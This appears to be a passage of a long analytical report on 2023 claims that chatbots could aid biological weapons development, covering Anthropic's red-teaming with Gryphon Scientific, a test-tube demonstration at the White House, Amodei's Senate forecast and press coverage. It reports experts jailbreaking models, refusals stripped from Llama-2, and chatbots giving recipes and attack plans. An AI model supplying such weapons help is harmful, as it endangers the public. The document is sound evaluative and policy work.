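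The experts used a secure connection to the model, without the monitoring and enforcement tools that protected the public version. They still had to learn to "jailbreak" the model, or get around its refusals, so it presumably kept some of its training to refuse.

Anthropic reported these conclusions:

- Current models could sometimes give accurate, useful and detailed answers at an expert level. This happened infrequently in most of the areas tested but frequently in others.
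- There were signs that models became more capable as they grew larger, and access to tools might improve them further.
- Without safeguards, models could speed up an attacker's work compared with the internet alone, and could make some tasks possible that the attacker could not otherwise do.
- Both of these effects were "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". The risks might become real in two to three years, rather than five or more.
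- Changes to training reduced harmful answers, and filters made it harder to collect the many pieces of expert information an attacker would need. Anthropic had added both to its public model.

Amodei had given the US Senate the same two-to-three-year forecast earlier that month.

The word "small" is part of the finding, though summaries can easily omit it. It is a judgement rather than a measurement, because Anthropic was estimating uplift over the internet and its post contains no results from people who had only the internet. Under future research, the company listed measuring how much models speed up harmful work, compared with a search engine for example, and called this "a very important experiment to repeatedly run".

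Anthropic also left the questions, scores, error rates and number of experts out of the post. It wrote that it had developed quantitative evaluations, but it published no numbers from them. It described the details as highly sensitive and said it was briefing governments and other AI developers. When Semafor asked about the findings in November, Anthropic declined to say more.

Some of the missing details came out in the *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023) on 6 December, when Casagrande took part in a Senate forum on AI.

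| | Anthropic, July 2023 | Casagrande, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Number not given | Several dozen, covering the whole technical path to a weapon |
| Attempts at each question | Not given | At least ten |
| Accuracy | Expert-level answers infrequent in most areas, frequent in others | Almost all questions answered accurately at least sometimes, some critical ones nearly always |
| Change between models | Signs that larger models were more capable | Earlier versions did significantly worse |
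| Scores and error rates | Not given | Not given |
| Comparison with internet search | Named as a future experiment | Preliminary results from a few teams in RAND's study |

### What the accuracy figures leave open

Gryphon repeated its questions because a language model can give a different answer each time. This was good practice, but answering correctly "at least sometimes" is an easy standard to meet. A model that gets a question right only 10% of the time has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of giving at least one correct answer in ten attempts. At 30%, the chance is about 97%. A model that is usually wrong could therefore answer almost every question correctly at least once. Gryphon's staff, who had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology, could pick out the correct answer, but a novice with ten conflicting answers might not be able to.

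Casagrande also reported that the models nearly always answered some critical questions correctly. This is stronger evidence, because a user could rely on the first reply. He didn't say how many such questions there were.

The error rate also matters because, as Anthropic pointed out, doing harm often requires many accurate pieces of information. Suppose a project needs 12 facts and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent and the user can't detect them, the chance of getting all 12 right is 0.8¹², or about 7%. At 95% accuracy, it is about 54%. A modest improvement in single answers can therefore greatly raise the chance of getting every fact right, and a model that seems close to useful may still fail most of the time. Without the error rates, outsiders could not tell which case was closer to Anthropic's model.

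According to Casagrande's statement, Gryphon worked with the developers to test versions that simulated how the models had performed several months or a year earlier. Gryphon asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and the earlier versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a study a year earlier would probably have found a low risk, and that a study a year later might find models that could truly help an attacker.

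This supports a forecast better than the Llama-2 hackathon did, because it measured a change in the models' answers. However, nobody tested whether people achieved more with the better versions. An improving model may first catch up with what a search engine already offers and only later go beyond it, and the speed of improvement doesn't show how far the model had got by 2023.

Casagrande wrote that the red teaming alone could not show whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a language model supplied it better than a search engine or a library. He called the lack of a large enough comparison a major shortcoming of the work so far. He was still "surprised and dismayed" by how much the models could provide.

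One of his examples shows why an expert might react this way. A member of his team who had done postdoctoral research in a lab studying a potential pandemic virus found that the models could help solve common problems with that virus at a postdoctoral level. Such help is closer to practical skill than a list of facts is, and a specialist is well placed to judge its quality. But this specialist already knew how to do the work and could fill in whatever the answers left out.

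### The box of test tubes

In the spring of 2023, Casagrande carried a small black box into a building next to the West Wing of the White House to brief officials on the danger. The best-known account, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), reports that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that an AI chatbot had given Casagrande the recipe. In a podcast, *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*, the reporter said she had heard about the briefing from government officials who were there.

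Later accounts differ about which chatbot was used. Hiebert (2025), in *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon*, which the Canadian magazine The Walrus republished, wrote that Anthropic's Claude had recommended the ingredients. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that it was Esvelt, the MIT biologist behind the classroom exercise, who asked ChatGPT for help assembling a pathogen that could cause mass death. He put the unassembled pieces into test tubes and packed the box, and a colleague, unnamed in that passage, took it to the White House.

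| Account | Who consulted the chatbot | Chatbot | Contents of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Law, August 2024 | Casagrande | "An AI chatbot" | A dozen test tubes of ingredients |
| Hiebert, July 2025 | Not stated | Claude | A dozen easily available chemical ingredients |
| The New York Times, April 2026 | Esvelt | ChatGPT | Unassembled biological pieces in test tubes |

The accounts agree on the main event, since Casagrande could well be the colleague who carried Esvelt's box. They disagree about who received the recipe and, in the two later articles, about which chatbot supplied it. The New York Times describes the box's preparation in the most detail, and its reporter had spoken to Esvelt, so its version is probably the best guide on this point. Gryphon was testing Claude for Anthropic at about the same time, which may explain why Claude is mentioned, but that is a guess. The two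 men may also have used more than one chatbot. Casagrande's statement to the Senate forum that December doesn't mention the box.

The disagreement matters because ChatGPT was a public product, while Gryphon had access to a version of Anthropic's model without some of its public protections. A recipe from ChatGPT would show that its safeguards had failed, whereas one from Gryphon's version would show what a model could do without those protections.

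Whichever account is correct, the demonstration does not justify Hiebert's claim that it "confirmed" that anyone with an internet connection could now conceivably create a weapon of mass destruction. Esvelt is a genetic engineer who had studied such threats for years. He knew which pathogen to ask about, could tell whether the instructions were accurate, and could handle the materials. He might have been able to write the list without a chatbot, in which case it added almost nothing to what he could already do.

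Making a working virus would also require assembling the separate ingredients in the dozen test tubes. Speaking to The New York Times, Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York who once worked in a Defense Department laboratory, compared viruses to fine clocks and asked whether an amateur could take a Swiss watch apart and put it back together. The officials at the briefing saw the ingredients, but nobody had shown that an untrained person could assemble them.

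The demonstration does support the narrower claims that a chatbot gave an expert instructions he judged accurate, and that a person with an expert's skills and contacts could get the ingredients. If Esvelt bought them without anyone questioning the order, the box was also evidence of weak controls on suppliers, which would strengthen the case for DNA synthesis screening.

To learn what novices could do, researchers would have to run a controlled comparison in which the novices chose the ingredients, and then a separate laboratory test with a harmless substitute. A box of test tubes is effective in a briefing because it is much quicker to prepare than such an experiment and easier to remember, but neither quality is evidence of what an untrained person could do.

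### The dispute over secret evidence

The testers had good reasons to withhold their transcripts. A list of the most important questions in making a weapon is already a partial guide to making one. An unreliable chatbot is less dangerous partly because a novice can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, and a transcript marked by experts would show which were which. Publishing successful jailbreaks would also help people get past the safeguards before developers could fix them.

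Secrecy can also make the danger look smaller in published studies than it is. CNTR's *Technological Implications of AI in Biorisk* (2024), from an arms-control research group, raises the possibility that researchers withhold alarming results as too dangerous to release and publish only the evaluations that find little risk.

In 2023, however, OpenAI and Anthropic published worrying conclusions while withholding most of the evidence behind them. This can distort the picture in the opposite direction, because readers see the warning but not the failed attempts and wrong answers that might temper it. Outsiders could not tell which distortion was larger. People with access may also misread a frightening transcript, and nobody without access can correct the mistake.

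1a3orn argued that anyone who seeks new laws based on secret evidence should meet a higher standard, and this applies especially to companies testing their own products. The developer pays the testers, decides what they may disclose and has a commercial interest in the rules that follow. Burden welcomed OpenAI's openness about the risks but warned that internal testing can create pressure to hide problems. A company's control over its own testing is a reason for caution whether it reports danger or safety.

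Casagrande's own December statement to the senators shows why early results need checking. He said that in the study RAND was running with Gryphon's help, groups with a language model had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than groups without one, but there was no significant difference on the scientific side. He called the finding preliminary because few teams had taken part. Seven weeks later, RAND announced that it had found no significant difference between the plans written with and without a model.

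Some details also stay secret for reasons that have little to do with security. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company hired to test a chatbot in 2025, told The New York Times that the chatbot had described a plan for a biological attack that shook him. He asked the newspaper to withhold the pathogen's name so as not to inspire anyone. He also declined to name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker. Naming the company would mainly help the public judge its product. Relman thought the safeguards it added after his tests were insufficient, but readers could not find out which company he meant.

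Scientists gave The New York Times more than a dozen chatbot conversations. As a compromise between publishing them and asking readers to trust its account, the newspaper showed them to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the proposed methods creative and realistic. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replied that the conversations were not detailed enough to let someone cause harm. Google added that its own biologists had found only public information in the conversations with its model.

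The review meant readers did not have to rely on one person's judgment, but it could not settle the dispute because the two sides were answering different questions. Kuhn considered what might help a skilled biologist, while the companies asked whether the text was enough to enable an attack. The scientists had also chosen which conversations to share, so the collection can't show how often a chatbot gives such answers. Esvelt withheld some of his own conversations as too dangerous, although he hoped public scrutiny would push companies to make their products safer.

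Anthropic proposed impartial outside organisations that could evaluate models while protecting evidence that has to stay secret. Such a body could read the questions and answers, check the marking and tell lawmakers whether the published summary was fair. It would need testers the developer had not chosen and the freedom to publish conclusions the developer disliked.

Much of what Anthropic left out in July 2023 did not need to stay private. Less than five months later, Casagrande gave the number of questions and attempts in a public statement without giving away any answers. Overall error rates, the number of testers and the marking rules would also have told an attacker very little. A company can also report what share of people succeeded with a search engine and what larger share succeeded with a chatbot without revealing what either group found. Anthropic could not publish that comparison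 in July because, by its own account, the experiment had not yet been done.

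## The forecast given to the US Senate

Amodei described Anthropic's biological tests to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, the day before the company published its own account. Computer science professors Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, testified with him. Amodei also explained the reasoning behind his two-to-three-year forecast, so readers can check each step.

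### Three time bands

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them to arrive. Short-term risks, such as bias, loss of privacy and misinformation, were already present or about to appear. Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology". Long-term risks, for which he gave no date, would come from much more autonomous systems and, at the extreme, might threaten humanity as a whole.

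He asked the senators to concentrate on medium-term risks. The short-term risks were in the news every day, and Congress was already considering proposals to deal with them. The long-term risks were too abstract and distant to make policy about directly, so he thought it might be best to work on nearer dangers as practice for them.

This gave Congress two separate reasons to act on biology. A senator who doubted the forecast could still accept that testing models for biological misuse would be good practice for testing them for other things. But the practice argument is not a reason to put biology first, and Amodei relied on the forecast for that.

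### From missing knowledge to an attack

His argument about biology has four steps:

1. Some of the work of causing harm with biology needs knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks and that takes specialised expertise.
2. Current AI systems can fill in some of these gaps, but "incompletely and unreliably".
3. A "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems expected in two to three years suggests a substantial risk that they will fill in all of them, unless appropriate safeguards are in place.
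4. Many more people could then have the technical capability for a large-scale biological attack.

The first step is plausible, but it differs from what others reported in 2023. With GPT-4, OpenAI was concerned about information that was public but hard to find, and Soice and colleagues thought published instructions were already detailed enough that a novice would need little more. Amodei did not say where the missing knowledge was. If it was scattered through specialist journals, a model could have learned it from them, but so could a patient person with access to a university library. If nobody had written it down, a model trained on text would have to work it out from related material, and someone would have to do experiments to check the answer.

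The second step was Anthropic's own finding, and the company kept the details private. The third step needs the most support because it extrapolates from a weak ability in 2023 to a dangerous one by 2026.

Amodei wrote that the power of an AI system is roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the training algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. At the low end, the product grows about 5.7-fold a year (2 × 1.4 × 2), or 32-fold in two years. At the high end, it grows 20-fold a year (5 × 2 × 2), or 8,000-fold in three years.

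These figures describe what goes into training. To predict a particular skill, a forecaster also needs to know how that skill changes as those inputs increase. Anthropic could have estimated this by asking models of several sizes the same questions and plotting their scores. Anthropic and Casagrande both reported that models were improving, but neither published such a plot, so the evidence supported the direction of the forecast much better than its date.

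The trend in average scores might also be a poor guide to when a model could fill in all the missing pieces, because that depends on the hardest piece. A hypothetical model could fill 8 of 20 gaps one year and 16 the next, yet still not finish soon. The last four may be hard for a different reason, such as a lack of published data, and more chips might not help much with them.

Amodei's example of fast progress was humour. He wrote that two years earlier people had thought it absurd that an AI system could tell a good joke, and that chatbots now often did. The example shows that confident doubts about AI can be wrong, which is a good reason to take his forecast seriously. But it is little evidence of how quickly AI would develop skill in specialised weapons work. The text that models learn from contains plenty of jokes, and anyone can tell whether a joke is funny, but neither is true of weapons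 work of this kind.

The fourth step moves from having knowledge to being able to attack. The missing pieces in Amodei's argument are all knowledge, so a model could supply every one of them and its user could still lack materials, equipment or practical skill. In the hearing, he called the difficulty of getting this knowledge "one of the things that currently keeps us safe", which implies that there are others. In writing, he allowed for some of this by saying only that the change "could" widen the range of people with the technical capability.

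### What would count against the forecast

The condition about safeguards makes the forecast hard to test. If no attack happened by July 2026, a supporter could credit safeguards like those on Anthropic's public model, while a sceptic could say there had never been much danger.

The phrase "substantial risk" causes a similar problem because Amodei gave no number. Suppose one person takes it to mean a 30% chance and a sceptic puts the chance at 2%. The first person then sees a 70% chance that the danger won't appear, and the sceptic sees a 98% chance. If it doesn't appear, the result favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.4 (0.98 ÷ 0.70), which shouldn't persuade many people.

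Testing models without their safeguards would be more informative, and a developer can do this with its own model. Independent testers could take the list of gaps Anthropic used in 2023, set the marking rules in advance and ask a new model to fill the gaps. If the best models in July 2026 still failed to fill several, the danger in the third step would not have arrived by the forecast date. But the list was secret, so testers would need Anthropic's permission.

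Outsiders can test the forecast more publicly with open-weight models. Amodei warned that even if responsible developers protected their models, bad actors could steal one, build their own or repurpose a powerful open-weight model. The hackathon with Llama-2 had shown how cheaply people could remove a released model's refusals. A capable open-weight model would therefore come close to meeting the forecast's condition that safeguards are absent, and outsiders could measure what it adds. To test the fourth step too, they would need to find out what people can do with the answers.

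### The written and spoken versions

Justin Hendrix, editor of the news site Tech Policy Press, published a lightly edited record of the hearing, *Transcript* (2023). He tells readers to check quotations against the video, and the text has obvious errors, including "philanthropic" for Anthropic. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that welcomed the discussion of extreme risks, has a cleaner version of the main quotations. The two sources give the same wording for Amodei's spoken forecast, which differs from his written one.

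| | Written testimony | Opening statement | Answers to senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood** | "A substantial risk" | "A substantial risk" | "Likely to come" |
| **Date** | Two to three years | Two to three years | 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024 |
| **Condition about safeguards** | In the same sentence as the forecast | Missing from the forecast | In a later warning about what happens without restraints |
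| **Result** | More people could have the technical capability to attack | Many more people could carry out attacks | "A really bad time" |
| **The word "grave"** | In the introduction and conclusion, about national security threats from AI | Right after the forecast, about biology | Not used |

The written forecast ends with the condition that safeguards are absent. In his opening statement, Amodei replaced that condition with "enabling many more actors to carry out large scale biological attacks" and called this "a grave threat to US national security". He then said that Anthropic had put protections in its own models. A listener could conclude that protections were useful, but not that the forecast depended on their absence.

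The change may have come from Amodei having to fit six pages into a short speech, but it made the forecast sound more certain. He went further later, when he used the phrase "likely to come" while answering a question about countermeasures. "Likely" usually means a probability above 50%, and a substantial risk can be well below that. Near the end of the hearing, he brought back a version of the condition when he warned of a bad outcome "if we don't have things in place" to restrain AI systems.

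### What the senators asked

Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, had read the written testimony and mentioned the forecast before any witness spoke. He said that "a number of you" had put the worst biological dangers two years away, and added that the time might be shorter. He left out the forecast's third year, the word "risk" and the condition about safeguards.

The first question Amodei was asked was about elections. According to Hendrix's transcript, Amy Klobuchar asked about faked political videos and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and musicians' incomes. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked who owned Anthropic, where chips came from and how much AI companies paid workers in Kenya. No senator publicly asked Amodei which gaps the models had filled, how often they were wrong or how they compared with a search engine.

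Blumenthal returned to biology twice. He described a superhuman AI that might develop a pandemic virus on its own, and suggested such systems were perhaps a couple of years away. This combined Amodei's medium-term risk, in which a person misuses a model, with the long-term risk of a system acting on its own. Amodei answered by separating the two, saying biological risks were two to three years away and truly autonomous models somewhat further.

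Blumenthal also asked whether a law should require testers to have suitable qualifications. He recalled Amodei telling him about a company that had used graduate students for work that Anthropic gave to leading biosecurity experts. Amodei declined to criticise any company, but agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise. He added that the rules should be easy to update, because a test that seems reliable can later turn out not to be.

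Bengio and Russell supported strong regulation, but neither gave a date for biological misuse or reported tests of what chatbots could do. Bengio wanted experts in AI, national security and biological and chemical weapons to work together on countermeasures. He also said that as open-source systems became more capable, people would need little expertise in biological weapons to misuse the systems. When he agreed with Amodei about the timeline, he was answering Blumenthal's question about superhuman AI, which he stressed could take a few years or a couple of decades.

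Russell proposed that regulators force companies to withdraw any system that broke certain rules, for example by "helping terrorists build biological weapons", in the Center for AI Policy's wording. He did not claim that chatbots could already provide such help. The hearing therefore added two respected supporters of regulation but no second source of evidence for Amodei's biological forecast.

### Putting biology first in testing

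Amodei asked Congress to require safety tests during a model's development and before its release. He said national security risks, including the misuse of biology, should have "top priority in testing" because they were imminent and severe. He added that the same tests could cover bias, misinformation, privacy and whether a system could escape human control.

A disease that spreads could do enormous damage whenever AI became able to give dangerous help with biology, but the timing affects how urgent the risk is. If that help were ten years away, testing for it would still be worthwhile, though there would be a stronger case for first addressing harms that people were already suffering.

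Amodei acknowledged that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and he thought this might be necessary. He also called the science of testing immature, and said that without good measurement, regulation would become a "rubber stamp". He therefore wanted more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, and for shared computing that independent researchers could use. Until that research produced better tests, a law requiring models to pass safety tests might miss real dangers or block harmless products.

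He used the same timetable to argue for moving chip production to the United States faster. He told Hawley that new plants would take perhaps five to seven years, while some "very scary applications" of AI were two or three years away.

### Other testimony in 2023

Amodei cited Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, as having raised similar concerns in March, but Matheny had described a different danger. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) listed the design of advanced biological weapons among the threats from AI and warned of pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature". He gave no date and did not mention novices. Amodei worried that AI would give more people the expert knowledge they lacked, which would be dangerous even if nobody designed a new pathogen.

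Matheny had only just begun to combine AI and biology in his testimony. Eight days earlier, in *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he had discussed them separately, linking new viruses to synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) and AI to cyber weapons and disinformation.

Matheny's emphasis changed again in April, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. His written statement, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), does not mention biological weapons. But FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) reported that he said in the hearing that using large models to develop "very capable biological weapons" posed grave risks. In RAND's video overview, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he says that new cyber weapons and bioweapons keep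 him up at night.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified on 16 May to the same subcommittee that later heard Amodei. According to The Washington Times (2023), he was reluctant to name the abilities that worried him until Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him. Altman then suggested that rules might apply to a model that could manipulate people's beliefs or "help create novel biological agents". Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI* reported that he later gave AI that could design new pathogens as an example of "scary AI". He presented these as examples of what to regulate, not as findings about GPT-4.

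In November 2023, Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told a Senate health subcommittee that two dangers deserved the highest priority (Inglesby, 2023, *Testimony of Tom Inglesby, MD*). The first was that AI might make it easier to bring back extinct viruses or release ones that now exist only in laboratories, and the second was that it might help create new viruses that could start a pandemic. His warning covered specialised tools for designing proteins as well as chatbots.

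| Date in 2023 | Witness | Danger | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Matheny | AI helps design advanced biological weapons | No date |
| 16 May | Altman | AI helps create new biological agents | No date |
| 25 July | Amodei | AI fills gaps in expert knowledge | Two to three years |
| 8 November | Inglesby | AI helps recreate dangerous viruses or make new ones | "Now or in the foreseeable future" |

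Inglesby was more cautious than Amodei about timing. He called the evidence preliminary and wanted more study, though he found the early studies that outside research teams had described to him "quite worrying". His footnotes also cite a Reuters report on the July hearing and Anthropic's post about its tests. The two men's warnings were therefore not fully independent, because they relied on some of the same evidence.

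Inglesby also noticed a gap in the executive order Biden had signed the week before. It required companies to report the results of certain safety tests but did not require them to run the tests, and he asked what the government could do if a model failed. His first recommendation was to require everyone buying made-to-order DNA to use a company that screens both orders and customers.

### Why a developer would warn about its own product

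Amodei may have given his warning because he had learned something from Anthropic's private tests that the public did not know. If the results were alarming, telling Congress was the responsible thing to do. He also asked for tests that his own models might fail, and accepted that the testing might slow the industry. Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023), published that morning, described Anthropic as known for releasing its technology slowly and carefully.

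The other explanation is that the warning helped the company. It presented Anthropic's technology as extremely powerful and Anthropic as the developer that took safety seriously. Required tests would cost every developer money, but a well-funded company that already ran them could afford them more easily than a new competitor. Amodei said the risks of the open-source models released so far were relatively limited, but he warned against uncontrolled releases of larger models in future. Restricting such releases would affect companies such as Meta more than Anthropic, which kept its weights private.

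Amodei himself raised part of this question when he asked why anyone who believed the risks were so severe would build the technology. He answered that AI could bring great benefits, that stopping development in the United States would hand the technology to adversaries, and that the best protections against powerful AI often require powerful AI. Being a leading developer also let Anthropic see dangers early and warn people. These reasons may be sincere and correct, but they all support continuing the business he ran.

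Hawley asked about power and money. Amodei said press reports that Google had invested $300 million for at least 10% of Anthropic sounded broadly correct. He said Google had no board seats and that the relationship mainly involved computer hardware. Hawley was worried that a handful of companies would control the technology and decide for themselves what counted as ethical. He did not accuse Amodei of exaggerating the biological risk.

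Altman's testimony in May fits both explanations too. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. That counts against the idea that he simply wanted to burden smaller rivals. But companies that invite regulation early may have more influence over what it requires.

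Bengio and Russell supported licensing and outside testing without running AI companies, so commercial interest can't be the only reason to favour such rules. The biological finding, however, came from Anthropic alone. Amodei told the senators that every official and research institute his company had briefed found the results disquieting, but he did not name them or say whether any had checked the work. He offered any senator a more detailed private briefing, but that information would also have come from the company whose claim they needed to check.

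## How the press reported the study and the testimony

Reporters described the results of the MIT classroom exercise, and then Amodei's forecast, to people who would never read a preprint or a witness's written statement. Comparing the news stories with the originals shows which parts of each claim reporters included and which they left out.

### The classroom exercise in June 2023

The journal Science ran an early story by Robert F. Service. According to MIT News, Service described Esvelt as warning that AI could help somebody with "no science background and evil intentions" to "design and order" a virus capable of causing a pandemic. That is a fair account of what Esvelt feared, but the students in the class only found four known viruses. They did not design a virus or order anything.

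On 16 June, Axios reported that genetic engineering and AI had "dramatically reduced" the skills, money and time needed to cause a catastrophe, although nobody had measured how much AI contributed. Later in the article, Axios gave good reasons to doubt this claim. It noted that identifying or designing a virus on a screen is different from making it in a laboratory and successfully releasing it, and that many leaders in the life sciences considered AI a distraction from more mundane failures in handling COVID.

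Axios also reported that the chatbots gave the students information "not commonly known among experts". The paper contains no such claim. Soice and colleagues wrote that the chatbots pointed to the same published methods an expert would have picked. Esvelt spoke to Axios, so he may have been the source of the claim. MIT News, run by the researchers' own university, repeated it in a summary of the Axios article.

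Business Insider's *AI chatbots helped college students come up with new pandemic pathogens* (2023) relayed the Axios report almost at once. The headline called the viruses new, which they were not, and its full version added that the students "could spread" them, though they had not obtained any. The article also said the chatbots had suggested viruses that would do widespread damage because they spread easily and few people were immune. That was true of smallpox at most, since the chatbots had described the other three as much less certain threats. But the article kept the paper's main caveat, that chatbots could not yet take someone without expertise all the way to a weapon.

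Piper (2023) put that caveat more plainly in the Vox article *How AI Like ChatGPT Could Be Used To Launch the Next Pandemic*. She wrote that, "so far", ChatGPT's instructions were "probably far too incomplete" for anyone but a virologist to use. She also discussed the baseline, which most reporters ignored. In her view, Google made it moderately difficult to learn how to commit an act of terrorism, because the first pages of results reveal little. She thought nobody could responsibly run a controlled experiment on how many lives this saves. Such an experiment couldn't responsibly involve real attacks, but RAND and OpenAI later found a safe way to compare people's plans and answers.

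Piper was less careful about ChatGPT's early behaviour, stating as fact that it had generally been willing to give "detailed, correct instructions" for a biological attack. But OpenAI's testers had found that many answers from GPT-4, a more capable model, were wrong or too vague to use.

A blogger reposted her article with a condensed version at the top. The condensed version left out her caveat and dropped a word from a quotation, changing the paper's "four potential pandemic pathogens" to "four pandemic pathogens". Soice and colleagues thought three of the four pathogens would probably not cause a pandemic.

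The Decoder, a news site about AI, departed furthest from the paper with its article *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses*. Soice and colleagues had written that chatbots could not yet guide non-experts to a pandemic, but neither the headline nor the article mentioned this. The article also called the exercise a field study by "Cambridge and Harvard Universities", a mistake that probably arose because the paper gives MIT's address as Cambridge, Massachusetts.

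The researchers share the blame for that headline. In the paper's summary, they warned that AI "threatens to allow people without laboratory training to identify, acquire, and release" dangerous viruses. The Decoder printed almost exactly this, but dropped "threatens to" and replaced the three verbs with "create". The caveat comes much later in the paper, so a reporter who read only the abstract and the summary would have missed it.

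In Argentina, El Cronista's *La escalofriante revelación de la inteligencia artificial* ("The chilling revelation of artificial intelligence") reported that the exercise had shown that anyone without scientific knowledge might be able to create a dangerous virus with ChatGPT or Bard. Esvelt had asked his students to find out whether chatbots would help someone create such a virus, but the article said he had asked them to create one.

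Axios, Piper and MIT News all described the participants as undergraduates. Soice and colleagues never did, and some of the participants were instructors. The error is small, but it makes the participants sound younger and less experienced than they may have been, and makes the chatbots' help sound more impressive.

The repetition also shows how much the reports depended on one another. Business Insider relayed Axios's report, Piper cited Science as well as the paper, and MIT News summarised other outlets' coverage of MIT's own research. A person could read five alarming articles that June about the same one-hour classroom exercise.

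Science|Business covered the story better later in the year. Its article opened with an experiment that would "send shivers down the spine", but soon said that a chatbot could not yet guide someone through creating a pandemic. It kept the caveats about missing steps and existing immunity, and quoted experts who doubted that the danger was near.

### The hearing in July 2023

Reporters at the Senate hearing could quote Amodei directly, so their stories differ mainly in where they began and ended the quotations.

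In the Reuters story *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, Bartz (2023) quoted Amodei as saying that AI tools "can fill in some of these steps", but ended the quotation before he added that they did so "incompletely and unreliably". The story also left out the phrase "substantial risk" and gave no date for the danger beyond calling it "medium-term". Bartz partly made up for this by reporting that, according to Amodei, AI could not yet help build a biological weapon.

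The Reuters headline was about the senators, but the story contains little to support it. The story quotes Blumenthal expressing alarm about human extinction and Hawley calling generally for safeguards. Neither quotation mentions biology, and most of the senators' questions that day were about other subjects.

TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) used the Reuters text under a new headline that ended "that could cause human extinction". The Turkish broadcaster had combined Blumenthal's remark about AI in general with Amodei's about biology. In a line under the headline, it also mistakenly called Amodei a senator, but it kept his statement that AI was not yet capable.

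Bloomberg's headline, *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023), could suggest that AI would operate the weapons, but Amodei was worried that people would use AI to help make them. Bloomberg reported in its first sentence that he had warned that AI was "much closer than anticipated" to overtaking human intelligence and helping to produce weapons of mass destruction. But in his written testimony, Amodei had called progress in AI predictable, and he gave no date for the more autonomous systems he considered a long-term risk. The rest of the article more carefully described the biological danger as a possibility.

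The Indianapolis Business Journal republished The Washington Post's story under the headline *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*. The story said all three witnesses had warned of serious harm within the next few years, such as terrorists using AI to create bioweapons. Bengio and Russell shared the general concern, but only Amodei gave a timeframe for biological misuse. The story first gave it as "in as little as two years" and later, more accurately, as two or three years.

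The Post was also unusual in reporting disagreement. It noted that not all researchers accepted the witnesses' timelines, and that exaggerating what AI can do might help companies sell it. But the disagreement was about "supersmart" AI, and the article presented no sceptic of the biological claim in its headline. One IBJ reader was sceptical in the comments, suggesting that the purpose of scaring people was to justify more federal regulation.

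The Fox News article *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns* (Kasperowicz, 2023) quoted Amodei most fully, keeping "incompletely and unreliably", "substantial risk" and the range of two to three years. It did not include the condition that safeguards be absent, but neither did Amodei's spoken forecast. Science|Business had less excuse for omitting the condition, because it quoted the sentence that immediately follows it in the written testimony.

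| Outlet | What the source said | Headline | Lost qualification | In the article? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics" | "Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses, study finds" | Chatbots could not yet do this | No |
| Business Insider | Chatbots named four viruses already in the scientific literature | "AI chatbots helped college students come up with new pandemic pathogens they could spread" | The viruses were known and the students obtained none | Partly: it reports that chatbots were not yet capable enough |
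| Bartz, Reuters | AI fills in some steps, "incompletely and unreliably" | "US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack" | The errors, the date and the word "risk" in the forecast | Partly: it reports that AI was "not yet capable" |
| TRT World | Amodei warned about biology, Blumenthal mentioned extinction | "US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI that could cause human extinction" | These were separate warnings | Yes, in the Reuters text |
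| Bloomberg | People might misuse AI to help make biological weapons | "Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons" | People would make and use the weapons | Yes |
| IBJ, from The Washington Post | One witness of three gave a date for biological misuse | "AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons" | The forecast was Amodei's alone | Partly: the date appears under his name |
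| Fox News | A "substantial risk" in two to three years without safeguards | "AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns" | The date and the condition about safeguards | The date, but not the condition |

The table compares headlines with sources, so it makes the coverage look worse than it was. Most of the articles included at least some of what their headlines left out. But a reporter could repeat every caveat in the paper and still not mention that the study lacked a comparison with a search engine, because Soice and colleagues had not listed this as a caveat.

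### Sceptical coverage and its own shortcuts

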